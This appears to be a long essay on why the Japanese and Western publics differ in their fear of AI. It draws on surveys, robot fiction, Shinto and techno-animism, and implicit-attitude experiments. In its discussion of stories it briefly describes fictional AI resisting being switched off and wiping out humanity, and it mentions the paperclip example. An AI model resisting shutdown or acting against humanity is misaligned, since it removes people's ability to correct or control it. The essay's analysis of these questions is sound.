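The Japanese public could be both "calm" and "pessimistic" about AI if most people were unimpressed by it, with few afraid and few expecting much benefit. By 2026, though, 47% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that AI products excited them, well above the American and British figures. Either Japanese opinion has warmed since the 2024 survey, or people can be excited about AI products without being hopeful about what AI will do for society.

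### Response styles

Part of the disagreement may come from response styles, which are habits of answering survey questions in a certain way regardless of what the question is. Some people tend to agree with any statement, some choose the middle of a scale, and others choose the extremes. If such a habit is more common in one country than another, the two countries' survey results will differ even when their publics hold the same opinion.

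Suppose that 50% of people in each of two countries feel nervous about AI, but in one country a fifth of those people avoid agreeing outright with survey statements about their feelings. Only 40% of that country's sample will agree that they are nervous, so a reader would think the country calmer than the other. If people there are just as reluctant to agree that they are excited, the country will also look less hopeful, and another reader could call it pessimistic.

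Japan's answers show some signs of this. Stanford HAI notes that Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about AI in Ipsos' 2025 survey. The statements covered understanding and trust as well as nervousness and excitement. In the 2026 figures, 31% of Japanese respondents were nervous and 47% were excited. These add up to 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither statement. In the United States, the two figures add up to 97%.

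Japanese respondents also often choose the middle option or say they are unsure. In Pew's survey, 55% were equally concerned and excited. Only South Korea had a higher share. When Pew asked whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% were not sure, more than in any other country.

A simple correction is to subtract the share who are nervous from the share who are excited. A general reluctance to agree lowers both figures, so much of its effect cancels out. The difference is +43 points for China, +16 for Japan, −31 for the United States and −33 for Britain. Japan still looks much more favourable to AI than the two English-speaking countries, though less favourable than China. The correction is rough, because a reluctance to agree might affect one statement more than the other, and the word a translator chose for "nervous" may be stronger or weaker than the English one.

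Questions that offer only two answers avoid the problem of respondents choosing the midpoint. Stanford HAI reports a survey that asked whether AI was more likely to create jobs or eliminate them. More than 60% of Japanese respondents expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. This is evidence against the claim that fear for jobs drives Japanese pessimism, and it suggests that the difference between Japan and North America is partly real.

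Japanese people will also give extreme answers when they hold a strong view. In the same Pew survey, 39% of them said they had no trust at all in China to regulate AI, slightly more than the 36% in Britain. Response style probably makes Japan look calmer about AI than it is in simple comparisons of how many people agree with a statement, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

### Fear of AI in particular jobs

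Dong and colleagues tried to explain why fear of AI varies between countries. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much a person needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, to do each job well. They then rated how much of each trait AI could ever have, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

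The team proposed that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the traits the job requires. Suppose someone thinks a doctor's warmth should be 80 and that AI could reach 60 at most. AI then falls short on warmth. If it meets the person's standard on five of the other seven traits, it scores five out of eight for that job, and the model predicts less fear than for a job where it scores two.

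Fear fell as the score rose, but only by about one point out of 100 for each extra trait. For individuals, the score explained less than 1% of the variation in fear, but it explained about 40% when the team compared average answers for each job in each country. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the model may predict which jobs a public will want to keep human but be almost useless for predicting one person's fears.

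Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. Those last three were also the only countries where fear did not fall as the score rose. Shinto and Buddhism can't explain the result in Turkey, which has no Shinto and no sizeable Buddhist tradition. Dong and colleagues decline to speculate about the exceptions, because a test across 20 countries will probably produce a few by chance.

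The researchers also checked whether fear was related to national measures that included wealth, religiosity and individualism. None had a statistically significant correlation with fear for any of the six jobs. This is only weak evidence against the broadest cultural explanations. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A measure of religiosity also doesn't distinguish a devout Catholic country from a devout Hindu one, so it can't show whether a particular religion matters.

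Respondents' guesses about their compatriots' average level of fear were mostly too high, and a cash-like reward for accuracy, tried in Britain and South Korea, didn't noticeably improve them. Impressions of what people in other countries worry about, like Erusian's, are probably no more reliable.

### Extinction when nobody mentions AI

Asking people about extinction without mentioning AI is one way to find out whether they connect the two. Elsey and Moss (2024) did this in *British public perception of existential risks*, a study for Rethink Priorities, the research group that also runs the survey of effective altruists. In the summer of 2024 they asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

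An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI or robots as a cause of human extinction. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25%, were also well ahead of AI. If living in the same country as the Oxford and London institutes made people worry about extinction from AI, the effect was small.

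More people choose AI when they see it on a list than when they answer unprompted. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, 17% chose AI. Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted in the later survey (58%), probably because most people in the later survey gave three answers while those in YouGov's gave about two. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction from AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

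The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of these risks, has asked Americans a very similar question four times. Otto, who reports the results, counts people as aware of the risk if their three answers include AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey. Each survey had about 300 respondents, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large for that. Otto calls the method rough and puts little weight on the 24% figure, since some respondents plainly don't take the questions seriously.

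An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, three times the 5% that AI researchers gave for a similar question. This difference is weak evidence that the public is more worried than the researchers, because people who have never considered a risk may choose a number almost at random, and most Americans in the Observatory's surveys did not mention AI when free to name any danger.

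### The alarm of September 2026

Well before Jacob Coxon's resignation made the idea famous, many Americans were willing to say that AI might destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so people can evidently find AI useful and still fear that it will destroy humanity.

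Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. Others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and that one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views. Axios attributes much of the effect to Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

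Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were more willing to listen because that spring they had turned against data centres. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. Which warning spread may have depended on chance timing.

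From 13 to 15 September, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news outlet Politico. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. On average, 12% thought this almost certain. In the United States, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The American total of 63% was close to the figures for Britain, Canada and France, and higher than those for Germany and Spain. About half in each country wanted a pause in AI development.

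On this evidence, most people in all six countries will agree that AI could destroy humanity, whether or not they live near an institute that studies the question. But "moderate" and "significant" are vague descriptions of risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might use either word, and so might someone who has only just heard of it. Public First also asked its questions in the week of the panic, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

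It is hard to show that the alarm changed many minds. The October 2025 poll asked how likely destruction was and the September poll asked how large the risk was, so the rise from 53% to 63% among Americans may come from the difference in wording. Answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated changed less. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but the sample of 1,277 is too small to be sure of a change of that size. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March.

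Many people who fear for humanity may be worried about something other than misalignment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The argument that spread from Berkeley and Oxford is mainly about AI acting on its own, so much of the public's concern may have other origins.

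The clearest change over a longer period is a political split in the United States. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups grew up with the same robot films, and they hardly differed in 2023. The gap opened within three years, perhaps because of party leaders, news sources or distrust of technology billionaires, so differences between countries could have equally recent causes.

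### The question nobody has asked in Japan

No pollster seems to have asked people in Japan and the West the same question about human extinction from AI. Public First left Japan out of its September poll. The World Risk Poll asked the same question in both places, but about harm of any kind, which could mean lost jobs or surveillance. So the premise of Benzon's question, that the Japanese public is less worried about extinction, remains an inference from questions about other things.

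Data from the six Western countries show that this inference can be unreliable. In Pew's survey, 39% of people in both Spain and Britain were mainly concerned, compared with 35% in France. Yet France, at 62.3%, was close to Britain on the risk of destruction (Loupia, 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*), and Spain was clearly below both. Even in Germany, more than half of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Germany's answers to Pew were almost the same as Japan's, so if the two countries were also alike on this question, a majority of Japanese adults would see at least a moderate risk.

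People in Japan may have heard less about the September warnings than people in Germany, where the news covered them heavily. A poll that found less concern in Japan would therefore need a second question about whether respondents had heard the argument, to distinguish those who reject it from those who have never heard it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's open question would be a good one to start with, because it gives respondents no scale with a midpoint to choose and no statement to agree with. Comparing each person's answers about AI with their answers about nuclear war or earthquakes would also reduce the effect of a general reluctance to express alarm. A few thousand interviews in Japanese, English and German would be enough. If about as many people in Osaka as in Birmingham named AI, there would be no difference in public belief to attribute to Shinto or *Astro Boy*, and the remaining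 question would be why the organisations grew up where they did.

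## Stories and religion as an explanation

People who attribute the gap between Japan and the West to culture have argued mainly from religious customs, comics, plays and films, and seldom from polls. Readers can check much of what they say against the same material.

### The case for a cultural difference

The best-known version of this explanation is *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018), which Joi Ito wrote while he ran the MIT Media Lab. Ito attributes Western wariness of robots to religion and to slavery on an industrial scale. He describes Jewish and Christian thought as placing human beings above the rest of creation. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and houses, so people have no special rank that a clever machine could threaten.

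Ito heard this argument in the late 1980s from a Japanese professor, who showed a picture of a factory robot that had a name, wore a cap and worked among people who treated it as a colleague. Osamu Tezuka, who created *Astro Boy*, said much the same about the Japanese and connected it with Buddhism. He said the Japanese see people, insects and rocks as all one, and "we accept robots easily" as part of the same world.

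Ito argues that slave owners lived in fear of a revolt, and that Western societies may since have transferred this fear to machines. The language used for machines gives the idea some support. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and engineers still speak of master and slave when one system controls another, as *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, an essay on the history of ideas about AI, points out. But the polls fit the idea badly, because Canadians are slightly more nervous about AI products than Americans, even though Canada never had large-scale plantation slavery. Ito only wonders whether the fear is almost unique to Judeo-Christian societies.

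In *'Rinri'* (2006), Naho Kitano, a researcher at Waseda University in Tokyo, explains in more detail how religion might make people comfortable with robots. Kitano writes that Japanese owners used to mark a tool with their name and the date of its first use, when it acquired a spirit. People still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning, and some drivers take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for robot safety and the success of the industry. Kitano connects these customs with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which literally means a reasonable way of keeping human relationships in order. On this view, an owner who treats a robot properly can expect it to behave well in return.

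The debate needs explanations like this one, which concern what people expect machines to do, but this one does not cover the whole argument about misaligned AI. Kitano describes a tool's spirit as being in harmony with its owner and even sharing the owner's identity, and she warns against confusing it with the independent robot minds of Western science fiction. People in Berkeley fear a system that pursues its own aims against its owner's wishes, and someone could hold every belief Kitano describes and still fear such a system. Ho (2020), in *Influences of religions on the Japanese conception of robots*, also suggests that people's warmth towards robots may not extend to AI, which is more abstract and often invisible, though Ho offers no data.

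### Spirits in tools

Scholars call the combination of animism and affection for machines "techno-animism". The philosopher Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traces the idea to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao at a design conference in Kyoto. Umesao said that as development destroyed the countryside, the gods of plants and animals had moved into buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he described people hanging New Year decorations on their cars and offering rice cakes to their televisions. The earliest use of the word Kureha found is in a 1983 essay by another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno.

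Kureha separates two claims that Okuno treated as one, that Japanese people see spirits in objects and that they are unusually friendly to robots. There is some evidence for the first claim. In two surveys, Japanese students were more likely than students in Britain and Ireland or in the United States to agree that things can have souls. Most of the comparative studies Kureha reviews do not support the second claim.

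People can also believe that an object has a spirit without liking it. A man who hits his television for showing a bad picture is treating it as alive, but not as a friend. In many Japanese folk stories, some at least five centuries old, household tools acquire spirits after long use, and some of these spirits curse people. Animism could therefore make people afraid of machines as easily as it could make them calm. Explaining Japanese calm by animism also requires explaining why people expect the spirits in machines to be kind.

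One answer is that the Japanese have always lived in harmony with nature and extended this attitude to machines, but Kureha cites historians who doubt that this harmony existed. One historian says whalers held memorial services for whales out of awe and fear. Japan also went through two periods of severe deforestation before it industrialised. The authorities and villages had practical reasons for saving the remaining forests, which they did by restricting felling and planting trees.

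In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi argues that techno-animism is a belief about what other people believe, and shows that some of its standard examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Shinto ceremonies to welcome factory robots were widespread in the early 1980s, but companies dropped them as robots became common. Several academic papers cite a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as a sign of Japan's blurred line between people and things. But the people behind it gave an Australian journalist practical reasons for using it, saying that the robot never forgot an anniversary and that families got the service free.

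Gygi accepts that people in Japan sometimes experience machines as alive, but attributes this to what the machines do. At a meeting of owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, one dog stopped in front of a paper screen and pushed its head through. The developers would have blamed a faulty sensor, but the owner blamed the dog's reckless personality. Western drivers do something similar when they suspect malice in a car that breaks down. If Gygi is right, people in Birmingham who live with a robot dog for long enough should become as fond of it as owners in Osaka do.

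Job security may explain better than religion why Japanese workers welcomed factory robots. Kureha mentions an argument that these workers did not fear for their jobs in the 1980s because large companies employed people for life. A worker whose employer would retrain him had little reason to resent a robot. Job security can't explain calm about extinction, but it weakens the evidence for techno-animism, much of which comes from those factories.

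### What happens in the stories

A few famous works show the contrast between Western and Japanese stories most clearly. The table also includes *Phoenix*, a long comic series that Tezuka considered his life's work.

| Work | Place and date | What the creation does | What happens to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Britain, 1818 | Murders people close to its maker, who abandoned it | Survives |
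| *R.U.R.* | Czechoslovakia, 1920 | Artificial workers revolt | All but one person dies |
| *Astro Boy* | Japan, 1952 | A robot boy protects people, although his maker rejected him | Survives |
| *Phoenix*, "Future" | Japan, 1967–68 | Computers that govern cities start a nuclear war | Dies out |
| *The Terminator* | United States, 1984 | A defence network starts a nuclear war | A remnant fights back |

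*Frankenstein* contains something close to an argument about existential risk. Victor Frankenstein begins making the mate his creature asked for, but destroys it because he fears the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger the human species. In *The Terminator*, a military computer decides that all people are a threat to it. In the sequel, we learn that it attacked when its operators tried to switch it off, and resistance to being switched off is also a step in the argument from misalignment.

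Astro Boy's story begins much like that of Frankenstein's creature. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, then rejects him when he realises that a robot will never grow up. But another scientist takes him in, and he goes on to defend people. As Benzon points out in *Who’s losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?*, robots in the comic are by nature unable to harm humans, and their rights and protection are a recurring theme. A child who grew up on *Astro Boy* might well wonder how robots should be treated before wondering whether they are dangerous.

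That difference is real, but the other works in the table fit it less well. In *Phoenix*, the same author who said that the Japanese quietly accept robots had computers wipe out humanity, 16 years before *The Terminator*. Robot rights are also a theme in *R.U.R.*, where the heroine comes to the factory hoping to free its robot workers. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes the robots' victory speech, in which they state their grievance: "Mankind gave us too little life. We wanted more life."

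Western fiction also has many friendly robots. Ito mentions R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and Rosie, the maid in *The Jetsons*. *Techno animism versus Replacement Theory*, a blog post comparing Japanese and American attitudes, adds Johnny 5 from the film *Short Circuit*. Isaac Asimov published *I, Robot* in the United States in 1950, two years before *Astro Boy* appeared. His robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being.

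Erusian also says the endings differ, with Western heroes proving superior to the robots that rebelled against them and East Asian heroes winning with technology copied from the enemy. In *Gundam SEED*, an anime series Erusian cites, genetically enhanced people are winning a war against ordinary people until the ordinary side steals their technology. In *Star Trek*, by contrast, enhanced people cause a disaster that leads the Federation to ban genetic engineering.

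The enhanced people in both series are human, so neither story is about AI. *R.U.R.*, the most influential robot story, doesn't fit Erusian's Western pattern, because the humans lose. With thousands of stories to choose from, a critic can find examples to support almost any claim about national character. A fairer comparison would take a random sample of robot stories from each country and have readers who didn't know the theory record how often the machines turn on people.

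### Robots in Japan before Astro Boy

Japanese readers encountered both fear and hope about artificial people almost a century before ChatGPT. Red Circle Authors' *The translation of the play R.U.R. (Rossum’s Universal Robots) in 1923* (2018) describes a boom in Japanese robot stories after the translation appeared, and the Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo staged the play in 1924. Minqiao Sun's *How the Image of “Robot” Changed in Japanese Modernism Period*, which draws on Japanese magazines that discussed the play, reports that a writer in a popular science magazine warned in 1925 that making artificial people might bring happiness for a while but leave the seeds of later disaster. Two years later, another writer in the same magazine thought that creating life would be a great achievement.

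The mood became more enthusiastic in the late 1920s, when American and British engineers exhibited machines that newspapers called robots. One of these, Televox, was a box that switched electrical equipment on and off by telephone. In 1929 the Japanese magazine *King* reported that Televox played cards, directed traffic and went to church on Sundays. Meanwhile, the American magazine *Popular Science* said that fears of a robot revolt were groundless and that robots were only tools. Neither country's coverage fits the theory that Westerners fear robots and Japanese people accept them because of animism. Sun attributes Japanese excitement mainly to admiration for Western science and to European avant-garde art, whose followers found beauty in machines.

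Gakutensoku, a large mechanical figure that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in 1928, does support part of Ito's case. Nishimura dismissed Western robots as artificial slaves and gave his own machine facial expressions, a crown of leaves and a pen. But *Japan’s Robots*, an article on Nippon.com, quotes an expert who thinks Gakutensoku stands apart from the main history of robotics, so the machine is better evidence of Nishimura's views than of Japanese attitudes in general.

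By the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan showed threatening robots arriving from abroad, according to *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) by Selma Šabanović, who studies how people and robots interact. Shinto doesn't easily explain these pictures, because the Japanese state was promoting it more forcefully in that decade than at any time since. Erusian's idea fits them better, since the danger in them came from foreigners who had better machines. Japanese images of robots also changed several times between 1924 and 1952, far faster than the country's religion.

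### How government and industry promoted robots

Šabanović argues that Japan's "robotics culture" is partly an invented tradition, a recent practice that its promoters present as ancient. She spent four months in a Japanese robotics laboratory in 2005 and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 others. Her paper opens with the World Expo held that year in Aichi, the centre of Japan's car industry. More than 22 million people visited, and about 100 kinds of robot cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The economics ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry. The Japanese Robotics Association and NEDO, a technology development organisation, wrote safety guidelines for the event so that no accident would put the public off robots.

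At its entrance, the robot pavilion presented mechanical dolls from the Edo period (which ended in 1867) as ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had become relatively obscure by the 1960s, when people revived interest in them, partly to answer the charge that Japan only copied foreign technology.

Engineers also helped build the tradition. Every PARO, a robot seal for elderly people, comes with a birth certificate from Nanto City, where its designer grew up, and he compares its manufacture to local crafts. Another team programmed a humanoid, HRP-2, to perform a folk dance. Some of the researchers Šabanović met cited animism to explain why Japan accepts robots. She had not asked about culture, but they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have encouraged such answers. However, she found the same claims in their publications.

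The HRP-2 team also thought about fiction when they designed the robot's body. They considered copying Astro Boy. They said they decided against it mainly because his slim, round body left too little space for the parts, but they also worried that people would object to making a boy work. They hired an artist from *Patlabor*, an anime series about robots that do construction and police work. Stories evidently influenced what these engineers built and how they presented it, but this doesn't show that stories made the public calm.

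The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson concentrates on the state. Her book *Robo sapiens japanicus* examines Innovation 25, a plan from Shinzo Abe's first government that included a story about the Inobes, an imaginary family of the future. She compares them with the Yamatos, a cartoon family from wartime Japan. Advanced robots are so expensive that they depend on public and corporate money, so she argues that they reflect their funders' priorities. One priority was caring for an ageing population without much immigration. Gygi reports that Abe promised 2.39 billion yen, about $21 million, for nursing-care robots.

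Robertson has both supported and questioned the religious explanation. Gygi quotes a 2010 article in which she put Shinto first among the reasons Japanese people see robots as benign. Later, in an interview with the anthropologist Daniel White, she said that the religious backgrounds of individual roboticists didn't seem to affect how they worked together. She may think that religion affects the public more than the laboratories, but her statements show how easily the same scholar can describe Japan's robots as a product of Shinto at one time and of industrial policy at another.

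The campaign has continued since Abe. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork at laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023, describes how officials, companies, journalists and academics in Japan promote care robots as already safe and efficient, often without considering the people who would use them.

This history is strong evidence against the claim that Japanese ease with robots is ancient, but weaker evidence against the claim that culture matters. A child who met friendly robots at the Aichi Expo may feel at ease with machines for life, even if the tradition is recent. Promotion also doesn't guarantee affection, as American technology companies have found with AI. The two explanations differ mainly in how long the calm should last. If it came from Shinto, it should persist, but if it came from government promotion and good experiences, one serious accident could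 end it. Promoting care robots also has little to do with superintelligence, so it may not have affected Japanese views on extinction.

### Variety within each region

Most of this debate compares Japan with "the West", meaning the United States. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, covers far more of the world. It followed a research project that held 20 workshops in places including Singapore, Russia, Egypt, Chile and India. Its premise is that people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them, and did so very differently in different religious, literary and cinematic traditions.

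Differences within regions are just as important for testing the cultural explanation. Cave and Dihal include a chapter on Soviet science fiction that covers both an evil robot and a funny one, and one on German fiction that covers hopes as well as fears. Other chapters deal with the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, an Italian comic about an android, and the robots of the Bengali film director and author Satyajit Ray. China has separate chapters on its philosophy, ancient thinkers, older science fiction and recent science fiction. Much of this material does not fit the claim that "the West" fears machines and "the East" welcomes them.

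The publisher's summary also says that Hollywood stories dominate ideas about AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". If so, there are few countries where people grow up only with local stories. *Terminator 2* was a great success in Japan in 1991, and Western children have watched *Astro Boy* since the 1960s. Researchers comparing cultures would do better to ask each person which stories they know than to guess from their nationality.

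The networks of people concerned about existential risk from AI extend to the book itself. DeepMind's ethics group helped fund the project, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the editors' research centre at Cambridge. The editors dedicate the book to Huw Price, who founded that centre and had earlier co-founded Cambridge's institute for existential risk. These ties don't discredit the book, whose contributors include several critics of the AI industry.

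### Why shared stories cannot explain a local cluster

Stories that nearly everyone knows can't explain why so few people joined the AI safety movement, or why many more of them live in Berkeley than in Cleveland. Hundreds of millions of people grew up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, but only an estimated 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Even if all of them lived in the United States and Britain, which together have about 410 million inhabitants, they would be fewer than three in every million.

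In a reply to Benzon, Erusian places the belief in a few subcultures around northern California but attributes it to a literary tradition found across Europe and North America. Erusian doesn't explain why such a widespread tradition would produce the belief in so few places. If the tradition were enough, engineers in Milan and Toronto would have formed similar groups in similar numbers.

A defender could argue that Western stories were necessary because they made people willing to listen, and that a few founders and donors then determined where the movement grew. This is a reasonable position, and it would explain why most Americans will tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity although few of them have read the arguments. But stories would then have no part in explaining why the movement grew in one Western city rather than another. Showing that they were necessary at all would require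 finding places with similar founders, money and access to the arguments but different stories, where the concern failed to take hold.

### What the founders read

Science fiction could still explain the cluster if it especially influenced the few people who started it. This explanation avoids the problem of scale, and some evidence supports it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of a technological Singularity, which Yudkowsky took up as a teenager. The founders also met on transhumanist mailing lists, and someone who already expected superintelligence could more easily come to fear it.

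However, the books the founders read gave at least as much reason for hope as for fear. Yudkowsky first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and he changed his mind without changing what he read. Shane Legg took his forecast from a book by Ray Kurzweil, who is an optimist. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in the novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines look after people. In all these books, machines become far more capable than people. The books plausibly led their readers to expect this, but they do not explain well why some of those readers concluded that such machines would kill everyone.

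The founders' argument also differs from the famous plots. Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots turn on people because people have wronged them. In Bostrom's paperclip example, the machine has no grievance and is doing what someone asked. Yudkowsky wrote an essay in 2007 against treating films such as *The Terminator* as evidence about the future. People can be wrong about what influenced them, so the essay doesn't prove that fiction hadn't influenced him. But if the founders had simply absorbed a story, their machine would probably have a motive more like those in the stories.

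Researchers' ideas about AI also influenced fiction. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film that made the murderous computer HAL 9000 famous. Both HAL and modern warnings about AI owe something to Good, so the resemblance between them does not show that the warnings came from the film.

Fiction clearly helped the movement recruit, since many LessWrong readers found the site through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story. But that story is about a boy who tries to reason well, not a rogue AI. It attracted people who enjoyed that way of thinking, and they later met the argument about AI on LessWrong. This fits the network explanation better than the idea that stories about dangerous robots made people afraid of AI.

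Japan has many science fiction readers, and some of them have read the same Western novels in translation. If those novels lead people to fear superintelligence, these readers should be more worried about it than other Japanese people with similar education. A cheap survey could test this, but it would not show whether the novels made their readers worried or worried people chose the novels. To establish that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read or watch particular stories.

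## Experiments on culture, stories and attitudes to machines

Psychologists have tested parts of the cultural explanation by giving people in different countries the same questions, pictures or games. Most studied robots, and hardly any asked about extinction. But their work can show whether people in Japan feel and act differently towards machines, as those who argue from Shinto and *Astro Boy* assume.

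### Asking people about robots

Many of these researchers use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire first developed in Japan. People rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers produce separate scores for attitudes towards interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and robots that have emotions. Higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

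Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the questionnaire to 467 people from seven countries. They concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese were concerned about the effect of robots on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative.

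The study's figures fit the stereotype better than this summary does. The Japanese were the third least negative of the seven groups about both interacting with robots and robots' social influence, and significantly less negative than the Germans on both. They were the most negative group only about robots with emotions, averaging 2.84 against the Americans' 2.77.

The country averages are also hard to trust. About half the participants came from online communities for fans of the robot dog Aibo, and these fans were more positive than the others. They made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese, but only 38% of the Germans and 24% of the 21 Mexicans. Two of the paper's tables also conflict. One gives the Japanese an average of 1.75 for interaction, while the other gives 3.23 for the Japanese fans and 2.07 for the rest, and the overall average can't be lower than the averages of both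 groups. The study gives no sign that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots, but it doesn't show that they are unusually worried about them either.

### Measuring associations by reaction time

People may also tell a researcher what they think their culture expects. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) raises this problem because the Japanese think of themselves as a robot-friendly nation. In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers often gave Shinto animism as a reason Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it.

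MacDorman and colleagues therefore used an implicit measure, which infers attitudes from reaction times. In their version of the implicit association test, silhouettes of robots and people appear on a screen, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, robots share a key with unpleasant words and people share the other key with pleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who associates robots with unpleasantness more strongly than they associate people with it should be faster when robots and unpleasant words share a key.

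The score, called D, is the difference between a participant's average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all their times across both rounds. If someone averages 700 milliseconds with one pairing and 800 with the other, and the standard deviation is 250, the score is 100 ÷ 250, or 0.4. By convention, a score of about 0.15 is a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

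The participants were 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Because 95% of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men in each group. The Japanese men reported many more experiences with robots, from reading about them to building them, and slightly warmer feelings towards them. But in the reaction-time test, the men in both countries preferred humans to robots by the same amount, 0.40.

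A second test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with people, and the association was slightly stronger among Americans (American men averaged 0.23 and Japanese men 0.15). Yet when asked directly, both groups said people were more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that Americans may associate robots with weapons because so much of the funding for American robotics comes from defence. A person can pick up that association from the news without being afraid of robots. The test also measures attitudes to robots only relative to humans, so it can't distinguish coldness towards robots from warmth towards people.

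In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test twice, with different Dutch and Japanese participants each time, and again found no significant difference between the two countries. The Dutch preferred humans to robots by 0.33 and the Japanese by 0.19 in the first experiment, compared with 0.25 for the Dutch and 0.29 for the Japanese in the second. The Japanese gave somewhat more positive answers on the robot questionnaire in the first experiment, but the two countries' total scores were almost identical in the second.

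These results have a serious weakness, since 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits didn't provide complete data. The two measures were also unrelated in Japan, whereas Dutch participants who gave more negative answers on the questionnaire tended to show a stronger preference for humans in the reaction-time test. At least one of the measures may therefore work differently in Japan, which makes the lack of a difference between the countries harder to interpret.

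### Animism and care for robots

Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of religion, because Japan differs from the Netherlands or the United States in many other ways. But if animism makes people calm about AI, more animistic people in Japan should be calmer than less animistic people there. In 2020, 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden answered a version of the robot questionnaire that asked about AI. In Japan, 44% thought at least one natural phenomenon or man-made object, such as a mountain or a house, was alive, compared with 26% in Sweden.

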